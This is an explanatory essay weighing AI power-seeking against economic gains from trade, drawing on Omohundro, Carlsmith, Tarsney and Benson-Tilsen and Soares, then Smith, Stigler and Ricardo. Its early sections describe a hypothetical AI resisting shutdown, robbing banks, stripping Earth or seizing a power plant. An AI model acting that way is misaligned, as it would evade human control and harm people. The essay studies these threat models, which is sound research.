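# Specialization and trade versus the accumulation of power: division of labor, comparative advantage and AI

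## What is the choice between specializing and accumulating power?

A person, firm, country or AI system specializes when it puts its effort into a narrow range of tasks and gets the other things it needs from others. It accumulates power when it gathers resources that serve almost any goal, such as money, computing capacity, energy, force and legal control. Nearly everyone does some of both. A dentist, for example, fixes teeth for a living and also saves for retirement. The choice is how to use the next hour or dollar, and writers disagree about what a very capable AI would choose. Many researchers on AI risk expect it to gather power, whatever its goal. Their critics draw on economics and expect an agent among productive neighbours to do better by sticking to what it does relatively well and buying the rest.

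If the economic case for trade also applies to advanced AI, even an AI indifferent to people would gain by keeping them alive, productive and willing to trade. Otherwise, people's safety would depend on the AI's goals and on whatever control people keep over it.

### The argument that power serves almost any goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) gave an early and influential version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. He expected sufficiently advanced AI of any design to have several "drives", including self-protection and the acquisition of resources. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. He often uses the example of a robot built to win chess games. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) argues that the robot can't win games once it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. Space, time, energy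 and matter help with almost any goal, and the goal of winning at chess gives the robot no reason to avoid harming others as it acquires them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that the robot would benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors, so it would have a motive to break into computers and rob banks.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the general claim its usual name, instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals share subgoals such as survival and the gathering of resources. Today the argument usually runs through power. In the version that the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lays out, it goes roughly like this:

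1. Power helps with a very wide range of final goals.
2. An agent that reasons well about means and ends will therefore tend to pursue power, even if its builders never asked for that.
3. High intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and aligning an AI with human wishes is hard, so builders cannot be very sure before release that they have removed the tendency.
4. An agent with superhuman abilities that pursues power would expose humanity to catastrophe.

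Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls power useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". He suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has. An agent with more options is more likely to have one that leads to an outcome it ranks highly. He also points to an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. The hiders even locked up ramps they had no direct use for, because the seekers could use ramps to get past their defences. The experiment is decent evidence for the first two steps in a very simple world, but weaker evidence about a world with markets, since one team's gain in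 hide-and-seek is the other team's loss and the players have nothing to sell each other.

Tarsney defends only part of the argument. He models an agent as choosing among branches of a decision tree, supposes that its goals were assigned at random, and asks which choices would best serve most such goals. He finds that power is a convergent goal, despite recent philosophical criticism of that claim. But he also proves that no measure of power of this kind can rank every pair of options, so the result often fails to predict what an agent will do. It predicts better when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This limit matters here because a large bank balance and a privately owned power station give an agent different options, and without knowing the agent's goal one may be unable to say which leaves it more powerful.

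### The economic reply

Most people in rich economies live well on one narrow skill. A dentist treats patients and uses her earnings to buy bread, petrol and the software on her phone. If she spent her mornings growing wheat instead, she would end up with less bread.

The reason is opportunity cost, which means what an agent must give up to produce or use something. The dentist gives up an hour of fees for each hour in the field, and those fees would buy far more wheat than she could harvest. Her gain from trade is what she ends up with beyond what she would have if she and the farmers left each other alone. Omohundro applies a similar rule inside a machine, where a rational system should divide its resources among its parts so that a little more would do equal good in each. If the rule is extended to the whole agent, it should stop gathering general-purpose resources once the next hour of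 effort would do more good in its own line of work. So the convergence argument doesn't require an agent to hoard endlessly regardless of what it gives up, and the dispute is about how much it would give up.

People put the economic case to Omohundro's side early. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) reports that J. Storrs Hall suggested in 2007 that powerful AI systems would behave ethically in order to gain from trade. In 2008, Mark Waser argued that cooperation and trade are themselves convergent instrumental goals, just as gathering resources is. On that view, the chess robot would hire and pay its tutor.

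A related objection is that humans plan well, yet mostly don't seek much power beyond what they need for food, shelter and safety. Carlsmith grants that this objection has some force. He writes that whether an agent seeks power in practice depends on how its capabilities, objectives and circumstances interact, but he does not think this breaks the link between planning and power. The dentist is about as strong as her neighbours, can buy what she needs from open shops, and would face the police if she robbed the grocer. The fact that she buys her food honestly is therefore little evidence of how an agent would behave if none of those conditions held.

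### Four ways to deal with other people's resources

An agent has four options when others have useful things. It can trade with them, or leave them alone and make do with what it has. It can also invest until it can produce everything itself and no longer needs them, or take what they have without their consent, which economists call expropriation. Omohundro's list of ways a system might get others' resources ranges from trade to manipulation, theft and murder.

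Benson-Tilsen and Soares put several of these courses into one mathematical model. Its universe consists of separate regions. The agent holds a pool of resources, assigns some of them to each region, acts there and collects whatever the action yields. Its utility is a sum over regions,

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

where sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent is indifferent to a region when the corresponding term is constant, so that nothing that happens there changes its score. Let region i be the place where people live, and let the agent be indifferent to it. Let u be the best total the agent can reach in all the other regions with no additional resources. Now suppose that some course of action in region i gives back everything the agent put in and yields something extra, and that the extra makes possible a plan elsewhere worth more than u. Then every optimal strategy draws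 resources out of region i.

Even if the agent cares slightly about region i, so that the region's best and worst states differ in value to the agent by at most Δu, the same conclusion follows whenever the plan elsewhere is worth more than u + Δu. In a toy version, each region is a row of bits. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy, and flipping a bit uses one. An agent that scores points for ones everywhere except in region h burns all the bits in h, or all but one, if the other regions start with enough zeros to flip.

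The proof addresses the second course, which is to leave others alone. The physicist Frank Tipler claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would simply ignore humanity. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that abundance elsewhere is not enough, because an agent can collect resources both there and on Earth. It would leave the Earth alone only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded. They estimate the yield at around 10⁷ joules of sunlight per square metre of land per day (about three kilowatt-hours), plus the energy stored in plants.

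The theorem is much less help in distinguishing trade from theft, because an ordinary purchase also brings in something the agent lacked and so also counts as drawing resources from the region. The choice between them depends on the assumption that the agent picks whatever serves its goal best. The paper says that such agents therefore trade and cooperate only as long as this gains them more than force or other means would. It accepts that trade may be the easiest way for a machine to get resources from people, as long as the machine is not much stronger than humanity as a whole. The model offers little help in determining how strong a machine would have to be for this to stop being true, because it accounts for other agents only by assuming that the machine can predict the results of its actions.

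Trade theory also has a gap, because economists usually measure the gains from trade against autarky, meaning self-sufficiency with little or no outside trade. They assume that each party keeps its own land, workers and know-how whether or not it trades, and that neither takes from the other. This is a sensible baseline for asking whether a country should lower its tariffs, but it matches only the second of the four courses. It leaves out the agent that spends years enlarging its abilities so that it can produce everything itself, and the agent that takes the other side's property. A proof that trade beats autarky therefore doesn't show that trade beats either of these, and the choice between specializing and accumulating power depends on those comparisons.

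### A translation AI that needs electricity

Suppose an AI system sells translations and has chips sitting idle because it lacks electricity. The figures in this example are invented. Each kilowatt-hour the chips use earns 30 cents from customers. The system could buy power from a utility at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, build its own plant for $6 million and generate power at 4 cents, or seize a plant that someone else has built. Building the plant has an opportunity cost of $800,000 a year, because the same $6 million would bring in that much if the system spent it on better translations.

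| Course | Yearly gain if the idle chips need 10 million kWh | Yearly gain if they need 20 million kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the utility alone, chips stay idle | $0 | $0 |
| Buy electricity | $2.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Build a plant | $1.8 million | $4.4 million |
| Seize a plant, before the cost of seizing and holding it | $2.6 million | $5.2 million |

At the smaller size, buying power is better than building generation, even though the system could generate power for less than half of what the utility charges. At the larger size, building is better by $400,000 a year, even though buying is $4 million better than leaving the chips idle, which is twice the gain from trade at the smaller size.

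Leaving the utility alone is best for the system only if the drawbacks of every way of getting extra power outweigh the benefits, or if its goal gives weight to leaving others undisturbed.

Buying electricity is the best choice only if the utility keeps selling it for less than the full cost of producing it at home, including opportunity cost, and the system can rely on the contract. If the supplier might cut the system off next winter, the real cost of buying is higher than the bill.

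Building the plant makes sense only for a system that has a large, lasting need for electricity and goals that extend far enough into the future. At 20 million kilowatt-hours a year, the plant saves $1.2 million annually on the power bill and takes five years to pay back its price, so it is useless to a system whose only goal is to finish tonight's contract. *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (Carlsmith, 2025) lists motivation over long time horizons as one of three prerequisites for concern, along with the ability to plan and incentives that make seeking power the most rational choice. Someone else owns the turbine, the land and the fuel, so even a system that intends to do without partners must first trade with the owners or take from them.

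Seizing the plant beats the best honest course in the table only if the theft costs the system less than $600,000 a year at the smaller size, or $800,000 at the larger. That cost includes carrying out the attack, guarding the plant afterwards, losing customers who won't buy translations from a thief, and the risk that the attack fails and the owners shut the system down. Carl Shulman (2010) argued in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that whether an AI would attack depends on how the outcome it expects from cooperating compares with the one it expects from an attack that may fail. A system that has a plausible chance of winning has less reason to attack than one that is sure to win, and better peaceful prospects reduce that reason further.

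## How does the size of the market limit specialization?

An agent benefits from specializing only if it can find enough customers. The division of labor is the splitting of production into tasks for different workers, firms or machines. The first three chapters of Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) explain how it raises output and why people often have to do without it. Smith argued that the extent of the market, meaning the demand a producer can reach at reasonable cost, limits how far production can be split. Economists call this Smith's theorem.

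### Pins, nails and ships

In the first chapter, *Of the Division of Labor*, Smith describes a small pin factory he had seen. Making a pin took about eighteen operations, such as drawing out the wire, cutting it, sharpening the point and fitting the head. Ten men shared these operations, and with poor machinery they could make about 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 per man. Smith thought that a man working alone, with no training in the trade, could not have made twenty in a day, and perhaps not one. On his figures, dividing the work multiplied each man's output by at least 240. Part of that gain comes from training and machines, but Smith argued that both resulted from the division of labor.

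Smith gave three reasons for the increase. The first is practice. A blacksmith who has never made nails manages 200 or 300 bad ones in a day, and one who makes them as a sideline manages 800 to 1,000. Smith had seen boys under twenty, who had never worked at anything else, make more than 2,300. The second is the time saved by not changing tasks. A weaver who also farms has to walk between the loom and the field, and then takes a while to get going again. The third is invention, because people who do one operation all day look for ways to make it easier. Smith tells of a boy who had to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine, and who tied a string from the valve's handle to another part of the engine so that it would work without him and he could play.

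None of this requires the workers to differ beforehand, so identical workers, or copies of one AI, could get the same gains by dividing work among themselves. But a man who makes 4,800 pins a day still needs other people to take his pins and supply his dinner. In the second chapter, Smith points out that people get their dinner by appealing to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker, because nobody can make enough friends to rely on kindness alone.

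Smith argues in the third chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*, "That the Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market", that people can specialize only if they have enough customers. In the Scottish Highlands, where families lived miles apart, every farmer had to be his own butcher, baker and brewer. A nailer who made 1,000 nails a day for 300 days a year would make 300,000 nails, but Smith thought that in the remote Highlands he could not sell even one day's output in a year. In a large town, he could make a living from the same skill.

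Cheap transport can bring distant customers within reach. Smith estimated that a wagon with two men and eight horses took about six weeks to carry four tons of goods between London and Edinburgh and bring four tons back. In about the same time, a ship with six or eight men carried 200 tons, a load that would have required fifty wagons, a hundred men and four hundred horses. William Playfair objected in his 1805 edition that such a wagon could carry eight tons, but the ship would still have replaced twenty-five wagons. The editor's notes in Econlib's text also report Playfair's remark that goods went from London to Calcutta by sea for the same price as from London to Leeds by land. Smith thought cheap water transport was why industry developed first along coasts and navigable rivers.

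Adam Smith also noticed that other people's power can shrink a market. The Danube was of little use to Bavaria, Austria and Hungary because none of them owned it all the way to the Black Sea, and whoever holds the lower part of a river can block the trade of those upstream.

### The fixed-cost condition

Smith used no algebra, but his argument is easy to put in symbols. Suppose a specialist pays a fixed cost F each year for tools, premises and training, and then a cost c for each unit. A generalist who makes the thing only now and then has no fixed cost but pays more per unit, g. If the specialist sells q units a year, specializing is cheaper when

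F/q + c < g.

Provided that g is greater than c, rearranging this gives the smallest market that can support the specialist:

q > F / (g − c).

F should include opportunity cost, such as the wages a nailer could have earned in another trade. Suppose, hypothetically, that F is $12,000 a year, c is 2 cents a nail and g is 10 cents. The nailer then has to sell 150,000 nails a year to match the farmers who make their own.

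| Nails sold per year | Specialist's cost per nail | Generalist's cost per nail |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $12.02 | $0.10 |
| 60,000 | $0.22 | $0.10 |
| 150,000 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| 300,000 | $0.06 | $0.10 |

At 300,000 nails, the nailer saves 4 cents on each, or $12,000 a year, which he and his customers can share. If delivering a nail to the buyer costs t, the condition becomes F/q + c + t < g. Cheaper transport cuts the cost of each nail and raises the number of people worth selling to. If transport cost 8 cents a nail or more, no number of customers would be enough.

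The inequality doesn't require somebody else to use the nails, so an agent's own needs can be large enough to support specialization. *The Equilibrium Organization of Labor* gives building maintenance as an example. Many buildings don't need a full-time electrician, so their owners call one in for the larger jobs, but very large landlords such as universities usually employ their own specialists for repairs and minor renovations.

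The translation system that needed electricity is in the same position as the university. Its own plant costs $800,000 a year and saves 6 cents on each kilowatt-hour (4 cents instead of 10), so building it saves money once the system needs more than about 13.3 million kilowatt-hours a year (800,000 / 0.06). The size of the market is therefore a reason to trade only while the outside market is large compared with the agent's own needs. If the agent grows much faster than the market, bringing work in-house will tend to become cheaper than trading.

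### Why one firm doesn't end up making everything

Smith's theorem left economists with a puzzle. If greater output always allows a finer division of labor and lower costs, the largest firm in each industry should undercut its rivals until none are left, yet many important industries have plenty of competitors. Alfred Marshall, the leading English economist around 1900, had several answers. One was that many savings come from the size of the whole industry or region, so small firms share in them. Another was that able entrepreneurs die and no business stays superbly managed for long. These limits would be weaker for a firm run by software.

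George Stigler (1951), in *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, found another answer by looking inside the firm. He treated a firm as a series of functions, such as buying materials, processing them, selling the product and giving customers credit. Each function has its own average cost, which depends on how much of it the firm does. If every function runs in fixed proportion to the final product, as when each hundred pounds of cement needs one bag, then the firm's average cost at output x is the sum

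AC(x) = a₁(x) + a₂(x) + … + aₙ(x).

Some of these costs fall as output rises, some rise, and some fall and then rise. The firm can't keep growing just to save money on the functions with falling costs, because rising costs in other functions eventually cancel the savings.

If the average cost of a task falls as more of it is done, a firm would do better to hire a specialist who works for the whole industry than to do the task itself. But a small industry may not have enough work to keep such a specialist in business. For example, sales may be too low to support a separate merchant, or interest in market news too low to support a trade journal, so each firm does these jobs for itself at high cost.

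Once the industry has grown enough, a new firm takes the function over. At first it is a monopolist, but it can't charge more than it would cost its customers to do the work themselves. As the industry grows further, more specialists enter and compete, and they may hand parts of their work to narrower specialists. Functions whose cost per unit rises with output are different, because a firm can do some of the work cheaply itself and buy the rest. A car maker, for instance, might make some of its engine castings and order the others from suppliers.

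So far this assumes that the cost of one function doesn't depend on the others, but Stigler knew that it often does. Steelmakers, for example, save heat by processing ingots straight after casting them, which is a reason to keep the two steps together. He thought functions more often compete for managers' attention, so a firm that drops one will usually expand the rest. In 1911, Lancashire textile firms that both spun and wove had 47,634 spindles on average, while those that only spun had 68,055. But the firms that did both had more looms on average than those that only wove, and Stigler thought the question needed much more study.

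The theory implies that industries go through a life cycle. Young industries are often what Stigler called "strangers to the established economic system". Nobody sells the materials and machines they need, so their firms make their own, and they also have to find skilled workers and persuade customers without help. As the industry grows, its firms hand many of these tasks to specialist companies, which is called vertical disintegration. When the industry declines, its suppliers decline too, and the surviving firms eventually have to take the tasks back and do successive stages of production themselves, which is called vertical integration.

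### How good was Stigler's evidence?

Stigler compared two surveys of American manufacturing companies. In 1919, 602 out of 4,635 companies, or 13.0 per cent, had plants at successive stages, so that one plant's product was another's raw material. In 1937, 565 out of 5,625 did, or 10.0 per cent. He admitted that the data were not conclusive. Companies with several plants had probably become more important in the meantime, so integrated firms might have produced a larger share of output even though they made up a smaller share of the companies surveyed.

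The 1937 list was also more complete than the 1919 list, which could account for most of the fall. If the 602 integrated companies of 1919 had all survived unchanged and the longer list had only added 990 companies with no successive stages, the share would have dropped to 10.7 per cent. A somewhat more convincing comparison covers only companies with plants in two or more industries, among which the share with successive stages fell from 34.4 to 27.5 per cent. But neither comparison separates growing industries from shrinking ones, and under the theory integration should move in opposite directions in the two groups.

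The history of cotton textile machinery fits the first half of the cycle well. Each mill originally built and repaired its machines in its own shop. Machine building then became a separate industry, and its firms gradually gave up mill design, direct sales to customers, and the production of locomotives and machine tools. The history fits the second half less well. When the cotton market shrank in the 1920s, the machinery firms branched out into paper machinery, oil burners and refrigerators. That made them less specialized, but adding new products is different from taking back functions they had once given to suppliers.

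Birmingham's gun trade around 1860 shows how far an industry can split into separate specialists. About 5,800 people worked in it, most of them in a small district around one church. A master gun-maker seldom owned a workshop. He bought barrels, locks, triggers and other parts from independent makers, then passed them along a chain of craftsmen who each did one step of the assembly or finishing. Moving parts between shops was cheap because they were close together. Location had a similar effect on American shoe factories in 1937, which averaged 137 employees in industrial areas and 314 elsewhere. Stigler concluded that a plant can be smaller and more specialized if other specialists are nearby. But he granted that the Birmingham system seems to have been bad at technical experiment, since American production methods later revolutionized the trade. This is some evidence against Smith's third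 reason, that specialized workers will invent better methods.

Birmingham also shows that an agent loses access to specialists when it leaves a large economy. Stigler quotes Benjamin Franklin, who explained that manufacturing was hard to start in a new country because each worker knew only his own part, so the few an employer brought over could do little without the rest. Stigler added that a small economy can copy a large one's current methods but not its way of improving them, because it lacks the specialists who work on improvements. A self-sufficient AI would face the same problem unless it could match the specialists' work.

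### Doctors and lawyers

Professional services are a good test of Smith's claim because people mostly use doctors and lawyers near home, so each town is roughly a separate market. In *Physicians' Services and the Division of Labor across Local Markets*, James Baumgardner (1988) found that American physicians specialize more where local conditions raise demand for medical care. Even among doctors with the same type of training, the range of procedures varied systematically from place to place. This fits Smith's claim, but it is a correlation, and some of it may arise because doctors who want a narrow practice move to large markets.

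Baumgardner's companion paper of the same year, *The Division of Labor, Local Markets, and Worker Organization*, argues that more people in a market do not necessarily mean a finer division of labor. Specialization rises with the number of local producers when they cooperate, but may fall when they don't. A doctor who does more of one procedure gets better at it, but may have to lower the fee to find enough patients. Each additional competitor can make this problem worse, giving doctors a reason to spread their work over more procedures.

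The best test of Stigler's argument is a study of lawyers, because it measures specialization by individuals and by firms separately. In *Specialization, Firms, and Markets*, Luis Garicano and Thomas Hubbard (2009) used confidential answers to the 1992 Census of Services, in which American law offices reported how many of their lawyers specialized in each of thirteen fields. Their main results come from about 6,000 offices in small, fairly isolated counties, because large cities might attract unusual kinds of legal work. Among these counties, they could assume that one twice the size had roughly twice the demand for the same kinds of work. They also adjusted for the mix of local industries and the size of local employers.

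In one study, doubling employment in a county goes with a 9.5 percentage point rise in the share of lawyers who specialize in one field. This supports Adam Smith's claim that the size of the market limits the division of labor. The share who work in firms where everyone has the same specialty rises by only 4.6 points, so about half of the extra division of labor takes place between firms and the rest inside them.

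How much law firms narrow as their lawyers specialize varies a lot with the kind of work. In fields that mainly serve individuals, such as criminal law and personal injury claims, firms narrow at about two-thirds of the rate at which lawyers do. In insurance and the defence of businesses against negligence claims, the ratio is about 40 per cent. In corporate law, tax and the other fields that help businesses plan deals, it is only 14 per cent, which Garicano and Hubbard couldn't reliably distinguish from zero.

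Their preferred explanation is that clients differ in how well they know what they need. A company with a disputed insurance claim can look for an insurance lawyer, but one planning a merger may not realize that it has a tax problem. The first lawyer it sees then needs to pass some of the work to a specialist, and is more likely to do so if the two share revenue in the same firm. The pattern across fields fits this explanation reasonably well, although the study has no direct data on referrals. A larger market seems to make individuals more specialized, as Smith said, but to make firms more specialized only where buyers can tell which specialist to go to.

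### When a growing market leads firms to make more themselves

Stigler's prediction depends on specialists being able to enter the market and compete. Walter Elberfeld (2002), in *Market size and vertical integration*, models firms choosing whether to make an intermediate good or buy it. With free entry and competition, firms buy more as the market grows, as Stigler predicted. But if entry into the supplying industry is restricted, or if the suppliers collude, vertical integration increases as the market grows.

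The power plant example illustrates why this could happen. A translation system that needs 20 million kilowatt-hours a year will build its own plant as long as a utility without competitors charges 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If new suppliers enter and the price drops to 7 cents, building makes financial sense only above about 26.7 million kilowatt-hours a year, so the system will buy its power instead.

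Stigler had already observed that high prices push buyers into making things for themselves. Before coal producers in Germany's Ruhr region formed a cartel in 1893, most of the steel industry bought its fuel on the market. As the cartel raised prices and imposed rigid terms of sale, steel companies began to buy their own mines. So did railway equipment and rubber companies, and even the cities of Cologne and Frankfurt. Price controls can have a similar effect. During and just after the Second World War, many American firms bought suppliers or customers; radio makers, for example, bought cabinet makers. They did this because a company that owns two stages of production can move goods between them regardless of the legal price.

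The rise of the large American corporation is the hardest case for Stigler's theory. In *The Visible Hand* (1977), the business historian Alfred Chandler described how integrated firms came to dominate many industries after the Civil War. Railways and the telegraph were then greatly enlarging the market, so on the simplest reading of the theory these firms should have been splitting up. Stigler thought economists paid too much attention to a few giants such as United States Steel, which mined its own ore and ran its own railways and ships.

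In *The Vanishing Hand*, Richard Langlois (2002) accepts Chandler's facts but argues that they reflect a passing stage. In his view, growing markets always tend toward finer specialization, but technology can change faster than the institutions that let firms rely on outside suppliers. The new factories of the late nineteenth century needed a fast, steady flow of materials that existing markets couldn't provide, so managers organized the flow themselves. As markets caught up, firms went back to buying from suppliers, and by the end of the twentieth century large integrated companies made up a shrinking share of the economy.

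The period before the Civil War fits Smith's theory well. Bad roads kept American markets small and separate, so merchants dealt in coffee, sugar, iron, cloth or anything else that offered a profit. As trade grew after 1815, merchants began to specialize by product or by task, nearly always in separate firms. The later part of the story is harder to test. Any integrated firm could count as a case where markets haven't caught up yet, unless one can say in advance how long that will take. Langlois also expects new integrated firms to appear when an industry has to reorganize quickly, as the Swiss watch industry did in the 1980s after Japanese firms developed electronic watches.

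### Coordination costs

Even in a huge market, specialists have to coordinate their work. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argue that in modern economies the need to coordinate usually limits specialization before the number of customers does. They point out that any large city has many pediatricians with much the same skills. If market size were the limit, each would have a separate specialty. Pediatricians generally don't specialize in single common diseases because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several specialists to find out.

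In their model, n identical workers form a team and divide a job into n equal sets of tasks. Output per worker, B(H, n), rises with general knowledge H and with the size of the team, because each worker can concentrate on fewer tasks. The cost of coordination per worker, C(n), rises with n as well. Larger teams give each member a smaller share of the output, and so more reason to shirk. They also offer more chances to misunderstand instructions, or to hold up the work and demand better terms. Trust and reliable courts lower these costs. What each worker has left is

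y = B(H, n) − C(n).

The best team size is the one at which an additional member raises B and C by the same amount, provided the market contains that many workers. If B still rises faster than C when everyone in the market has joined, the size of the market is the limit, as Smith said.

Suppose that B is 10√n and C is n, which are invented functions of the kind Becker and Murphy use. A worker alone nets 9. In a market of nine people, the best team includes everyone and each member nets 21. In a market of twenty-five, the best team again includes everyone and each member nets 25. In a market of 1,000, the best team still has only twenty-five members, so the additional people don't increase specialization. If the cost of coordination falls by half, the best team grows to a hundred and each member nets 50. Doubling B at the original cost, which is roughly the effect of greater knowledge in the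 model, also increases the best team to a hundred.

Becker and Murphy use the same reasoning against Smith's pin factory example. England had several such factories and pins were cheap to ship, so the owners could have merged and divided the work more finely. They didn't, presumably because the combined factory would have cost too much to run. Becker and Murphy also criticize Stigler's claim that a function whose unit cost falls with output may be too small to support a specialist. A firm could perform that function for all its competitors while carrying on its ordinary business. If ten cement makers each need a testing laboratory, one of them could run it and sell tests to the other nine. Stigler therefore needs a further reason why firms don't do this, such as an unwillingness to depend on a rival.

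These are good objections, but it is hard to separate the effects of market size and coordination costs in practice. Becker and Murphy concede that the pin factories may have served separate local markets, and that pediatricians who seem alike may differ in quality. Cities have more customers and also make it easier for specialists to work together, so even the careful study of lawyers can't show which matters more. "Coordination cost" is also a broad term that explains little if it just means whatever prevents further specialization.

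Researchers can explain more about specialization when they look at particular costs. In *Coordination, Switching Costs, and the Division of Labor in General Medicine*, David Meltzer and Jeanette Chung studied why American hospitals increasingly use hospitalists, doctors who treat only patients in hospital. A separate hospital doctor makes a patient's care harder to coordinate, but saves the family doctor from going back and forth between office and hospital, much like Smith's weaver between loom and field. They report strong empirical support for a model that weighs one cost against the other.

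In Becker and Murphy's model, a team can be a single firm or a chain of independent firms, so the model does not determine who owns what. Better contracts and courts make it easier to specialize by trading with others. An organization that gets better at coordinating its own members may instead become more specialized internally and buy less from outside.

### Reading an AI developer's choice to make chips or power

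An AI developer that designs its own chips or builds its own power plants could be accumulating power for its own sake, or it could have one of the several ordinary commercial reasons that the theories above suggest. These theories predict different later behavior by the developer.

| Reason for making it in-house | What should lead the developer back to buying |
|---|---|
| No supplier makes the right kind | Suppliers learn to make it |
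| The developer's own needs cover the fixed cost | Its needs shrink, or outside prices fall |
| A few suppliers charge far more than their costs | New suppliers enter and compete |
| Suppliers can't deliver fast enough | Their capacity catches up |
| The developer wants control of the resource | Nothing in the table above; it will pay extra to keep control |

A developer's decision to build a power plant is therefore weak evidence about its motives. The evidence would be stronger if the developer paid much more for the plant than the same electricity would cost from several reliable suppliers, or built far more capacity than it could use or sell at a profit.

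Failing to go back to buying electricity is harder to interpret, because the fixed cost of a plant matters only before the developer has spent it. At a market price of 7 cents, the translation system, which needs 20 million kilowatt-hours, would not build a plant. But if it had already built one and couldn't sell it, it would keep running it until the market price fell below 4 cents, even if it had no interest in power for its own sake.

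## What does comparative advantage prove, and how large are the gains?

Smith's pin makers gain by dividing their work even if they all start with the same abilities. Parties whose abilities differ have a further reason to trade, even when one of them is better at everything. The economist David Ricardo gave the classic example in 1817 in *On Foreign Trade*, a chapter of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

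### Ricardo's cloth and wine

England needs the labor of 100 men for a year to make one unit of cloth and 120 men to make one unit of wine. Portugal needs 90 men for the cloth and 80 for the wine. Portugal has an absolute advantage in both goods, meaning it can make each with fewer inputs.

It may seem that Portugal has no reason to buy English cloth, since it can make cloth with ten fewer men. But those 90 men could have made wine instead, and Portugal is especially good at wine. The opportunity costs are:

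| | One unit of wine costs | One unit of cloth costs |
|---|---|---|
| England | 1.20 cloth (120/100) | 0.83 wine (100/120) |
| Portugal | 0.89 cloth (80/90) | 1.13 wine (90/80) |

A party has a comparative advantage in a good if it can produce that good at a lower opportunity cost than its trading partner. England has one in cloth and Portugal has one in wine. Neither party can have a comparative advantage in both goods, because a party that gives up little cloth for its wine must give up a lot of wine for its cloth.

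Suppose England trades one unit of cloth for one unit of Portugal's wine. England then gets its wine with the work of 100 men instead of 120, and Portugal gets its cloth with the work of 80 men instead of 90. If each country wants one unit of each good, the two together need 390 men without trade and 360 with it.

Both countries would gain at other prices too. England gains whenever it gives up less than 1.2 units of cloth for a unit of wine, and Portugal gains whenever it receives more than 0.89.

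| Cloth paid for one unit of wine | Men England needs to get a unit of wine (120 if it makes its own) | Men Portugal needs to get a unit of cloth (90 if it makes its own) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90 | 89 |
| 1.00 | 100 | 80 |
| 1.10 | 110 | 73 |
| 1.19 | 119 | 67 |

Labor costs set the ends of this range, but the price within it depends on how much each side wants the other's good and how well it bargains. If the goods trade one for one, England gives the work of 100 men for the work of 80. Ricardo pointed out that such an unequal exchange couldn't last between Yorkshire and London, because capital would move to wherever it earned more.

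### The theorem and its assumptions

Suppose party 1 needs a₁ hours of labor to make a unit of wine and b₁ to make a unit of cloth, while party 2 needs a₂ and b₂. If a₁/b₁ is greater than a₂/b₂, then by trading at any price between these two ratios (in cloth per unit of wine), each party can have more of at least one good and no less of the other than it could have alone.

For the proof, suppose a unit of wine trades for p units of cloth. Party 1 can make a unit of wine in a₁ hours, or make p units of cloth in p × b₁ hours and swap them for the wine. Trading is quicker if p is less than a₁/b₁. Party 2 can make a unit of cloth in b₂ hours, or make 1/p units of wine in a₂/p hours and swap them for the cloth. Trading is quicker if p is greater than a₂/b₂.

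Only the ratios matter. If Portugal became a thousand times more productive in both goods, its opportunity costs would stay the same and both sides could still gain, although the theorem doesn't ensure that English workers would earn much. This is why people cite comparative advantage as a reason for a vastly superior AI to trade with humans. The proof rests on these assumptions:

- Each party owns its land, tools and output securely.
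- Exchange is voluntary, so either side can turn down a price worse than its own opportunity cost.
- Each party has a fixed stock of labor, which can't move to the other's territory.
- Transaction costs are low. These are the costs of finding a partner, agreeing on terms, checking the result and enforcing the deal.
- A party that doesn't trade is left alone with what it has.

In Ricardo's example, no price leaves both countries better off if shipping and dealing use up more than about 14 per cent of the cargo in each direction, which is a fairly tight limit on transaction costs.

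On the third assumption, Ricardo wrote that English capitalists and the consumers of both countries would be better off if the capital and labor that made English cloth moved to Portugal. If English workers became as productive there as the Portuguese, the two units of each good would take 340 men, compared with 360 under trade. He thought capital mostly stayed at home because owners feared for property they couldn't watch over and people disliked living under foreign governments and laws. Similarly, if Portugal could cheaply add workers of its own, making cloth at home would no longer mean giving up much wine.

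The gains also last only as long as relative costs differ. Ricardo imagined England finding a better way to make wine. With his figures, once a unit of English wine takes about 89 men, making it means giving up 0.89 units of cloth in both countries, and neither can gain by trading. Portugal still makes wine with fewer men than England, and its methods haven't changed, but it has lost its trade. If English wine comes to need even fewer men, the countries may switch places, with England making the wine and Portugal the cloth.

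### Who gets the gains?

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the gains are split fairly. At a price of 1.19 units of cloth per unit of wine, England saves the labor of one man on each unit of wine it imports, while Portugal saves the labor of 23 men on each unit of cloth, though both are still better off than without trade.

A small party often does well out of trade. Suppose that England has 22,000 workers, enough to make 100 units of each good, and Portugal has only 170. Even if all the Portuguese make wine, they produce about two units, so England must still make nearly all its own wine, at an opportunity cost of 1.2 units of cloth per unit. English buyers will bid for the cheaper Portuguese wine until its price also reaches 1.2 units of cloth. Portugal then gets a unit of cloth for the work of 67 men instead of 90, a saving of about a quarter. England gains practically nothing, because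 the world price stays at the larger party's opportunity cost and the smaller party gets the whole difference between the two countries' costs.

This works only if the buyers in the large country compete. A single English company that bought all the wine could offer just over 0.89 units of cloth per unit of wine, and Portugal would still be slightly better off accepting than making its own cloth. A large AI system that bargained as one buyer would be more like this company than like a country of competing merchants, so its size alone would not ensure that its human partners got most of the gains.

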